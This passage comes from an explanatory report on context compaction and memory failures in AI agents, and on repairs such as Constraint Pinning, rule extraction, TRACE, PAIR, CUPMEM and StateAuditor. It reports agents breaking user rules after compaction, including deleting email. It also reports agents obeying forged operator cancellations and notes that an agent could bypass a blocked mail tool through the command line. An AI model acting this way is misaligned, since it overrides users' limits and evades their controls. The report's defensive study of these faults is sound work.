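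Repeated misrouting probably also does more harm than the same number of scattered errors. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, but a session stuck on the wrong server has few good answers to help it recover. Laban and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts. The poor answers stay in the history, so the session could keep producing more of them for a while after its requests return to the right server.

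### How often do real sessions reach compaction?

In the Copilot data, only 7.8% of sessions compacted at least once, but those sessions used 44.2% of all tokens. Among sessions with prompts over 100,000 tokens, 22.6% compacted at least once. Most sessions that compacted did so only once, but a few did so up to 40 times.

Zhu and colleagues studied 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, recorded by 43 developers, and found a compaction in 9.7% of them. The rate was 4.5% for Claude Code and 18.4% for Codex, which they consider consistent with Codex's smaller context window. About 86% of the compactions happened while the agent was working, not when the user sent a message, so the user may not have noticed them. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* gives an overall rate of 8.8% for a larger version of the dataset, with 8,058 sessions.

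These rates are similar, but the methods differ. Copilot's figures come from data that the product reports. Zhu and colleagues had to infer compactions from token counts. They counted one when the input fell by at least 64,000 tokens from near its peak and didn't soon recover, so they would have missed smaller ones. The developers they studied were their own colleagues, who may use coding agents more heavily than most people. The Copilot sample covers only the United States.

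Copilot compacted sessions at a median of 66% of the model's context limit. Compactions clustered near 50%, 65%, 80% and 100%, and even a single model could have several trigger points. A compaction typically removed 73% of the tokens, so a session may already have lost a user's rule while the user believes there is plenty of room left.

A provider can also make compaction more frequent for everyone by changing a setting. Vaughan (2026), in a personal blog, reports that on July 13 Codex cut the context window for GPT-5.6 Sol from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, which OpenAI described in its release notes as a correction. The usable part fell from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens. With 20,000 tokens of fixed text and 5,000 for each tool call, as in the earlier example, an agent that compacted only when this space ran out would have made 47 calls before its first compaction instead of 66.

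No compaction rate appears to be public for general chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Tibo writes that a growing share of Codex sessions used compaction in 2025, and that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, but gives no figures for either. Liu and colleagues had no information on whether tasks succeeded, and the released TraceLab data leaves out the conversations. It is therefore unknown how often compaction causes a failure in ordinary use, or how common incidents like the deletion of Summer Yue's email are.

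With millions of sessions, even rare faults matter. The Copilot sample contains about 1.05 million sessions with a compaction, averaging 1.7 compactions each, or roughly 1.8 million in a week. A fault that affects one compaction in a thousand would occur about 1,800 times in that week, but an engineer who tried 100 compactions would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

### Missing memories and stuck sessions at OpenAI

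According to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI began investigating missing ChatGPT memories on November 6, 2025. These memories are notes that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to another. On its status page, OpenAI first reported a partial recovery for some users and warned that memories created during the incident might still have gaps. It later reported that engineers had found the root cause and that all affected services had recovered. The notices don't explain what the cause was, how many people lost memories, or whether every missing memory was restored.

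Users can do little about such a loss themselves. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* recommends keeping a copy of the memory list, but users can't paste the list back in. They have to ask ChatGPT to remember each item again.

Users on OpenAI's forum have also reported losing conversation history. In *[Bug] ChatGPT — Global Reset Bug* (2025), from November 19, a user describes threads reverting to an earlier state and new messages disappearing. In *Critical Bug Report*, another user describes losing long conversations after weeks or months. Nobody has independently confirmed these accounts, and they can't show how common the problem is, because people whose history is intact have no reason to post.

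When a conversation disappears from a user's screen, it may have been deleted, or it may still be stored but fail to appear. In *Critical*, a thread about lost ChatGPT data, one user says that conversations missing from the screen are still in the file ChatGPT produces when users export their data. Another replies that the export gave them nothing they could open. If the first user is right, the fault was in retrieving or displaying the history, and engineers could restore it.

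A provider's compaction service can also slow down. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* recorded an incident that lasted at least 100 minutes. In an undated forum thread, *Automatically compacting context*, users describe Codex sessions that seemed stuck while compacting. One finished after about 15 minutes, and another worked after the user switched models. A delay like this doesn't necessarily lose any information, but a user who gives up and starts a new session loses the old context.

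In October 2025, the Codex team investigated complaints about declining quality and found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team removed it. Another cause was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Like Anthropic's routing fault, such bugs can spoil a session without removing anything from its history.

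### Finding a small fault in production

Average test scores are a poor way to find faults like these. Suppose a model normally solves 70% of the tasks in a benchmark but only 50% on the wrong type of server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points. Even if 16% go there, it falls by only 3.2 points, which is within the margin of error of about four points for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

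A common rule of thumb gives the number of tasks needed in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d*, where *p* is the average success rate:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

To detect a drop of 0.16 points, engineers would need about 1.3 million tasks with the fault and as many without it. If they compared the two types of server, the difference would be 20 points, and about 100 tasks on each would be enough. The hard part is knowing which groups to compare. Canary releases, in which a provider tries a change on a small group first, have a similar weakness, because an average over the group can hide a few very bad sessions.

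Anthropic used benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups in 2025, but by its own account it relied too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints rose on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The company's privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. These rules protect people like Ruth, whose mailbox is private, but they make faults that appear only in real conversations harder to reproduce.

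After the routing fault, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. OpenAI's Codex team tested each type of hardware and moved all its staff to the setup customers had. It also changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that had handled it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

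Seven months after Anthropic's promise, its tests again failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The promised server checks might well have caught another routing fault, but the reasoning bug was in Claude Code, and a benchmark that never leaves a session idle wouldn't trigger it. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that it will test changes that could make the model less capable more broadly, try them for longer and release them gradually. It will also give its automated code reviewer more of the related code. When engineers gave the reviewer the necessary code and reran it on the faulty change, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6, though a test on one known bug doesn't show how many others it would catch.

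Outsiders can't check most of this. They can't confirm which servers handled their requests, whether Anthropic runs the tests it promised, or whether, as it says, it never reduces quality because of demand. Liu and colleagues had data only from the users' side, and Zhu and colleagues say they could only infer how the providers route requests and manage caches. Users can't easily inspect the model's reasoning either. It is encrypted in the logs that Claude Code and Codex keep on a user's machine, and Cherny has described a setting that hides it from Claude Code's display.

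The token counts in those logs are readable, though, and the reasoning bug should have left a pattern in them. After a break of more than an hour, an affected session would keep missing part of the cache on later turns, even when the user replied within a minute. The TraceLab data includes timestamps and cache counts for Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to June 2026, which covers the period of the bug. Zhu and colleagues didn't look for this pattern, but other researchers could look for it in their data.

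## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

Only a provider can fix its servers, but anyone who builds a harness can change how the harness stores rules, summaries and remembered facts. The easiest repair with good evidence for it is to keep the user's rules out of the summary.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen proposes Constraint Pinning, in which the harness copies each rule into a separate buffer that compaction can't alter. After every compaction, the harness puts the rules back into the context word for word, then checks that the new context still implies them. The method doesn't change the model or its tools.

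Agents with pinned rules broke none of them in the 189 episodes of the main test, while agents broke rules in 30% of episodes after ordinary compaction. A larger run with five of the models also had no violations, which puts the true rate on these tasks below about 1.4%. The harness resends the pinned text, about 47 tokens, with every call. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million tokens, that adds 14 cents to a 300-call job without a cache.

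Pinning a rule could work simply by making agents refuse too much. To check, Chen gave three models seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. They completed 99% of these with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in an uncompacted history. The difference is about eight actions in 84 attempts, which is clearer evidence that pinning does no harm here than that it helps.

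Another defence, which labels text from outside sources as untrusted, left violations at 43%, compared with 40% for no defence. Labelling the remaining text can't restore a rule that the summary has dropped.

Pinning still worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. Agents broke the pinned rules more often, in 17% of episodes, when a recent message claiming to come from the operator said they were cancelled. Adding a note that conversation and tool content could not override the pinned rule reduced this to 10%. Real and forged cancellations both reach the model as text, so Chen concludes that rule changes need a separate, trusted channel. If Ruth wants to withdraw her rule about client messages, a settings page would be safer than a sentence in the chat.

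Restating the rule after compaction did not always stop Wang and colleagues' inbox agent from deleting email. Chen's agents faced one forbidden request in a short context, while the inbox agent could keep working until its context reached 100,000 tokens again. The two studies also used different models, but the zero in Chen's test is probably a best case for long jobs.

### Finding the rules to keep

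In Chen's scenarios, the rule appears in a turn of its own, so it is easy to tell what to pin. But ordinary users mix rules with requests. A user may ask for an email to Sarah and add, in the same sentence, that they want to see every draft from now on.

Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find such rules. It reads each user message as it arrives, along with the assistant's previous message, to make sense of phrases like "do that going forward", and the list of rules found so far, to avoid duplicates. They prompt the model to check whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If the answer is unclear, the model leaves the instruction out. If it would clearly still apply, the model writes it as a one-sentence rule, with a short quotation as evidence, and the harness adds it to the list. At compaction, the harness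 appends the whole list to the summary.

The next table compares compliance with and without the list. The last column shows the upper limit, which is compliance when the researchers themselves added the rule after the summary.

| Histories | Rules found | Summary only | Summary and list | Rule added by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Web research | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
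| Chat | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

Asking the summariser to preserve every standing instruction is simpler but helps much less. On the chat histories, it raised compliance from 54.6% to 65.5% with gpt-oss-120b as the summariser and from 56.2% to 71.2% with Qwen3.

The extractor's running time depends on how many messages the user sends. Processing a 100,000-token history took 0.03 seconds with a single user message and 12.93 seconds with an average of 257 user messages, or about 0.05 seconds per message.

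The extractor most often missed rules about actions, such as a ban on sending email, and losing these rules can do the most damage. It found 88.2% of them overall and 82.7% in chat. The compliance test was also favourable, because the question came directly after the list. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the 126 rules they collected from real software issues, or how often the extractor stores an instruction that the user meant for only one message. A list full of such instructions could make an assistant needlessly restrictive.

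The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a company policy that the agent opens in a file. It also only adds to its list, so stored rules can go out of date. If Ruth says on Thursday that routine replies no longer need her approval, the list may contain both her old instruction and the new one, and the model has to infer that the new one applies.

### Letting the software enforce the rule

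A rule enforced by tool permissions still applies if a summary omits it, because the harness controls which tool calls run. If the delete tool in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment had required approval, a model that had lost the rule would have triggered an unwanted approval request instead of deleting email. Ruth's harness could hold every message addressed to a client until she approves it.

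A permission can block a forbidden call only if the software can recognise it. The program that graded Chen's benchmark could recognise forbidden calls from details such as the recipient's address or the price of a purchase, so it could have blocked them before they ran. But a permission can't easily enforce a request to cite primary sources, because that concerns the content of an answer. An agent with several tools may also get around a block, for example by sending email through a command line after the harness has blocked the mail tool.

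Approvals take time, and a user who has to approve fifty messages a day may stop reading them. Neither Chen nor Wang and colleagues measured how well permissions work in practice.

### How summaries disrupt the work

Keeping rules separate doesn't help an agent that loses track of the task itself. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this problem on 147 AppWorld tasks, using MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser. Agents in AppWorld can look up most facts again. With context limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarising or slightly better. Summaries were clearly better only at the smallest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% when the oldest text was dropped.

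Lost facts are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected that a summary weakens the effect of recent events on what the agent does next. To measure this, they sampled 24 possible next actions from each of several versions of the same history. They then compared how often each action came up with how often it came up when the agent had the full history. If those frequencies are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for one version and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on for the full history, the distance between them is

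½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …).

A distance of 0 means identical behaviour, and 1 means that no action occurs in both. After a correction for random variation, the average distance was 0.149 when the agent had an earlier summary plus the recent work in full. It was 0.233 when a new summary had absorbed the recent work, and 0.289 when the recent work was missing altogether. By this measure, summarising preserved about 40% of the recent work's influence:

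(0.289 − 0.233) ÷ (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.40.

Agents working from summaries also had trouble stopping. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, they chose to finish in 44.6% of samples at the last decision before the end of a task, compared with 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest text and 66.6% with the full history. An agent that doesn't recognise that a job is finished may repeat part of it.

Min and colleagues can't fully separate the possible causes. A summary may omit what the agent has just learned, misstate the agent's progress, or contain the right information in a form the model uses poorly.

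### Testing a summary by what happens next

Their repair, TRACE, judges a summary by the agent's next few actions. At each compaction, TRACE restores the apps to their state at that moment. It then runs the agent several times from the old context and several times from the summary, and counts the actions that the apps block or that repeat an earlier call. If *z* is 1 for such an action and 0 for any other, the burden of a run of *K* actions is

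*G* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ.

A summary's score is the average *G* with the old context minus the average *G* with the summary. Suppose the agent wastes 0.4 actions on average with the old context, 0.9 with summary A and 0.5 with summary B. The scores are −0.5 for A and −0.1 for B, so B is the better summary. Another model then rewrites the summary prompt using a record of which summaries scored higher, but not why. The researchers run complete tasks to choose among the rewritten prompts.

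In initial results, the new prompt beat existing ways of shortening the history on AppWorld tasks of every difficulty level, and the number of steps stayed close to that with the full history. A prompt tuned with MiniMax-M3 also worked for Kimi-K2.7-Code, which solved more tasks with it than with the full history.

Most of the extra computation comes before anyone uses the prompt. Measuring blocked and repeated actions alone took 4,640 short runs at 590 compactions. Once developers have tuned the prompt, using it requires no extra model calls.

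However, TRACE has a serious limitation. A summary that drops Ruth's rule loses no points when the agent sends a client's email without asking her, because that action is neither blocked nor repeated. TRACE also penalises an agent for rereading a file, even when that is sensible.

### A few summaries do most of the harm

A later study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), followed runs to the end of the task. At each of 197 compactions in AppWorld, the researchers continued the run nine times from the full context and nine times from the summary, with no further compaction.

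| Effect of the compaction | Number, of 197 |
| --- | --- |
| Made the rest of the job longer | 151 |
| Added more than five steps | 12 |
| Added more than ten steps | 3 |
| Lowered the success rate | 47 |
| Lowered it by more than 50 points | 11 |

Most compactions therefore added a little work, and about one in 18 did severe damage. With nine runs on each side, one different outcome is enough to count as a change, so some of the 47 changes may be due to chance, though the 11 largest drops are much harder to explain by chance.

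Whether a run failed was also a poor guide to which of its summaries were bad. In the 15 failed runs, 43 of the 67 compactions made no difference to the success rate, while 27 compactions in the successful runs lowered it. An engineer who reads only failed runs would blame many harmless summaries and miss some bad ones.

Min and colleagues also prove that the harm adds up exactly. If *H* is the drop in the expected success rate caused by one compaction, then

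success without compaction − success with compaction = average total of *H* over a run.

Suppose an agent would succeed 90% of the time without compaction. The first compaction lowers its chance of success to 85% and the second lowers it to 70%, so the losses are 5 and 15 points, or 20 in total. The losses add up because *H* compares the contexts before and after each compaction on the assumption that no more compactions follow, so each loss starts from where the last one ended. Repairing the few worst summaries should therefore raise the overall success rate.

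PAIR, the repair in this second study, uses as few runs as it can to find those summaries. It tests every compaction with one pair of runs, then runs a second pair on the half that look most harmful and a third pair on the worse half of those. This averages 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 pairs per compaction. A model then reads the confirmed cases and revises the relevant sections of the summary prompt.

PAIR's prompts succeeded more consistently over repeated runs than the other shortening methods on three benchmarks, which covered app use, office work and retail customer service. Results were close to those without compaction and sometimes better. Like TRACE, PAIR can only correct harm that it measures, so it won't protect a rule unless breaking that rule affects the task score or the length of the run.

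### Dropping text and training the agent

*Beyond Compaction* (2026), by Semenov and Dorofeev, proposes structured eviction, in which the harness removes parts of the history in an organised way. The remaining text keeps its original wording, so it can't pick up the unsupported claims that models add to summaries. But any rule in the removed text is lost. Chen notes that work on eviction, like other work on compaction, has aimed at task accuracy or speed and hasn't measured whether rules survive.

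Another approach is to train the agent to work from summaries. Min and colleagues describe two methods. ReSum summarises the history periodically and can also train the agent, while SUPO trains summarising and tool use together by rewarding good results. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has also trained a model on its own summaries. Such training may help by giving models practice at continuing from a summary, which Salle and colleagues suggested some models have had more of than others.

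But many developers can't retrain the model they use, so a better summary prompt is their practical option. Training also shares a weakness with TRACE and PAIR. A reward for finishing the task doesn't train the model to preserve a rule that the task never tests.

### Does it help to compact earlier?

Summaries of shorter histories keep more rules, which seems to be a good reason to compact early. In the tool-use tests, retention of a rule in the first message was 36% at 100,000 tokens, 59% at 50,000 and roughly 90% at 10,000. But a harness that compacts every 50,000 tokens has to do so twice in a session of 100,000, and the rule has to survive both times. If its chances are the same each time, we get

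| Compact every | Compactions in 100,000 tokens | Chance that the rule survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 tokens | 1 | 0.36 |
| 50,000 tokens | 2 | 0.59² ≈ 0.35 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 | 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |

The advantage of shorter histories disappears almost completely. This happens whenever the chance of survival falls exponentially with length. If a summary of *L* tokens keeps a rule with probability e^(−*L*/*k*), a session of *N* tokens has *N*/*L* compactions, and the chance of surviving all of them is

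(e^(−*L*/*k*))^(*N*/*L*) = e^(−*N*/*k*),

which doesn't depend on *L*. In this example, *k* is about 95,000 tokens.

But the second summary may be less risky than the first. To do better than one compaction at 100,000 tokens, it has to keep more than 61% (0.36 ÷ 0.59) of the rules that reach it. A rule that has survived once may stand under its own heading in a short summary, where the next summariser is less likely to miss it. In Dennis and colleagues' test of facts, later rounds kept about 89% of what the first had left. At that rate, 53% of the rules would survive both compactions. But Zahn and Chana found that the second round lost more than the first. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't show whether a second is less risky.

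Compacting earlier can also reduce the total number of tokens sent to the model. If 20 calls each add 5,000 tokens, the requests total 1.05 million tokens when the harness compacts at 100,000 tokens and 550,000 when it compacts at 50,000, not counting the fixed text and the summaries. But the extra compaction may make the agent repeat some work, as most compactions in the PAIR study did. Five extra steps near the 50,000-token limit would use up half the saving.

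Storing rules separately removes part of this dilemma. A pinned rule is never summarized, so the number of compactions doesn't affect whether it stays in the context. Developers can then choose the compaction threshold based on how it affects the task and the cost.

### Revising old facts when new ones arrive

A memory store needs a different repair, because it may hold an outdated fact alongside the current one. CUPMEM, a prototype from Chao and colleagues, resolves such conflicts when it stores new information. It sorts facts about the user into ten areas of life, such as health, living arrangements and transport, and into 33 narrower slots. Some slots, such as how the user gets to work, normally hold one current value, while others can hold several.

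Suppose the store records that a user cycles to work, and the user now mentions a broken leg. A model extracts the injury and files it under health. CUPMEM then searches for older entries that the injury might affect, including those in related areas such as transport, and finds the cycling entry. Another model call decides whether to keep that entry, replace it, mark it as out of date, or mark the user's current way of commuting as unknown. "Unknown" seems right here, because the user hasn't mentioned an alternative. If the user later asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, CUPMEM checks the assumption behind the request against these marks before the model answers. The old entry stays in an archive, so the assistant can still answer questions about last year.

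With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. When asked about changes, the model recognised 91% of direct ones and 89% of knock-on ones. It rejected 78% and 75% of the false premises, respectively, but adapted its advice without prompting in only 32% and 43% of cases. Requests that need this unprompted adaptation are the most common kind, since people asking for a weekend plan don't usually mention which of their circumstances have changed.

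The fixed set of slots also limits what CUPMEM can revise, because the slots describe the user's own circumstances and have no obvious place for the new address of Ruth's accountant. Chao and colleagues warn that mistaken revisions could make an assistant overrule preferences that are still valid. The extraction and the decisions also require more model calls when the system stores a session.

Ordinary code may be enough to handle direct changes. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (2026), by Reddy and Challaram, resolves conflicts between memories with fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. The simplest rule groups entries about the same fact and uses the one with the latest date. Results in the Graphiti test improved by 30 points when the search put valid facts first, which suggests how much such rules can help.

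Such rules take very little computation, but they depend on correct dates and on matching entries about the same fact. They therefore can't catch knock-on changes like the one caused by the broken leg.

### Checking the answer before the user sees it

CUPMEM's weak results on everyday requests show that a correct memory doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) therefore checks the answer itself. In its example, a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, but the assistant drafts weekend ideas that still depend on the user being in Seattle.

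Listing a draft's assumptions and comparing them with the memory store fails when the draft never states the outdated assumption. A checker based on GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption 88% of the time when the user asked about it directly and every time when the request contained it, but only 38% of the time when the request was open-ended.

StateAuditor, Sun and He's system, therefore also lists what has changed about the user and checks whether the draft fits each current value. For each change, a model must supply one quotation for the old fact and one for the new fact. Ordinary code then checks that each quotation matches a single entry in the store and that the entry for the new fact has the later date. If the draft depends on an outdated fact, a model rewrites it and tells the user about the correction. If the current situation is unclear, the system answers and asks the user to confirm.

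The table shows results on STALE, with direct changes before the slash and knock-on changes after it. The "first version" checked drafts without the step that proposes changes and verifies their quotations.

| System | Recognise | Reject | Adapt | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check of the draft | 61.5 / 29.0 | 21.5 / 12.5 | 63.5 / 49.0 | 39.5 |
| First version | 79.5 / 67.5 | 74.5 / 57.5 | 72.5 / 60.0 | 68.6 |
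| With proposed changes | 80.0 / 63.0 | 80.5 / 62.0 | 80.5 / 75.5 | 73.6 |

Checking drafts produced most of the improvement, and the new step added another five points. More computation alone doesn't explain the extra gain, because a version with the same evidence and number of calls but without that step scored 69.2%. When users asked directly about knock-on changes, though, the full system did slightly worse than the first version.

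StateAuditor adapted far more often than CUPMEM, but the scores don't show which repair is better because the two studies used different models and, for their main results, different judges. Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote the drafts in the StateAuditor study, adapted more often without repair than GPT-4o-mini did with CUPMEM.

The check on quotations rejected all 900 test cases with a wrong date, a missing quotation or a similar fault. But it wrongly accepted all 290 cases in which both quotations were real and the newer one didn't make the older one obsolete. Turning the check off made no clear difference to accuracy on a sample of 100 scenarios.

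The system costs about $0.34 per scenario and adds an average of 5.1 seconds to each reply, and more than 8.1 seconds to one in 20. In tests where nothing had changed, it rewrote 80% of good answers, mostly to add a question asking the user to confirm something. Depending on the judge, between 56% and 94% of these rewrites were unnecessary. A version that rewrites only for facts it classifies as outdated changed 3% of the good answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Sun and He recommend this version where needless questions would be a problem.

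The system made no significant difference to accuracy on a harder set of 120 scenarios. Its only evidence is the memory store, so it could accept a note that was never true, such as the one that lists Ruth's unsent draft as sent.

### The repairs compared

Each percentage in this table measures a repair's change from its own baseline. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs.

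| Defect | Repair | Measured effect | Cost | Remaining failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary drops a rule | Constraint Pinning | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | About 47 tokens | Forged cancellations, and rules nobody has identified |
| Summary drops a rule | Separate extractor | Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96% | 0.03 to 12.93 seconds per 100,000 tokens | Misses 5–10% of users' rules, and any that arrive in files |
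| Summary drops a rule | Tool permissions | Not measured in these studies | Users' time for approvals | Rules that software can't check |
| Summary disrupts recent work | TRACE | Better AppWorld results than other shortening methods | Many short runs in advance | Ignores broken rules |
| A few summaries do severe harm | PAIR | Most consistent shortening method on three benchmarks | About 1.75 pairs of runs per compaction, in advance | Ignores harm that the benchmark doesn't score |
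| Store keeps an outdated fact | CUPMEM | STALE score rose from 8.7% to 68.0% | Extra model calls when storing a session | Adapts unprompted in only 32–43% of cases |
| Search returns old and new versions | Rules based on dates or validity marks | Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3% in Graphiti | Little computation | Wrong dates and knock-on changes |
| Answer relies on an outdated fact | StateAuditor | STALE score rose from 39.5% to 73.6% | About $0.34 per scenario and 5.1 seconds | Needless questions, and notes that were never true |
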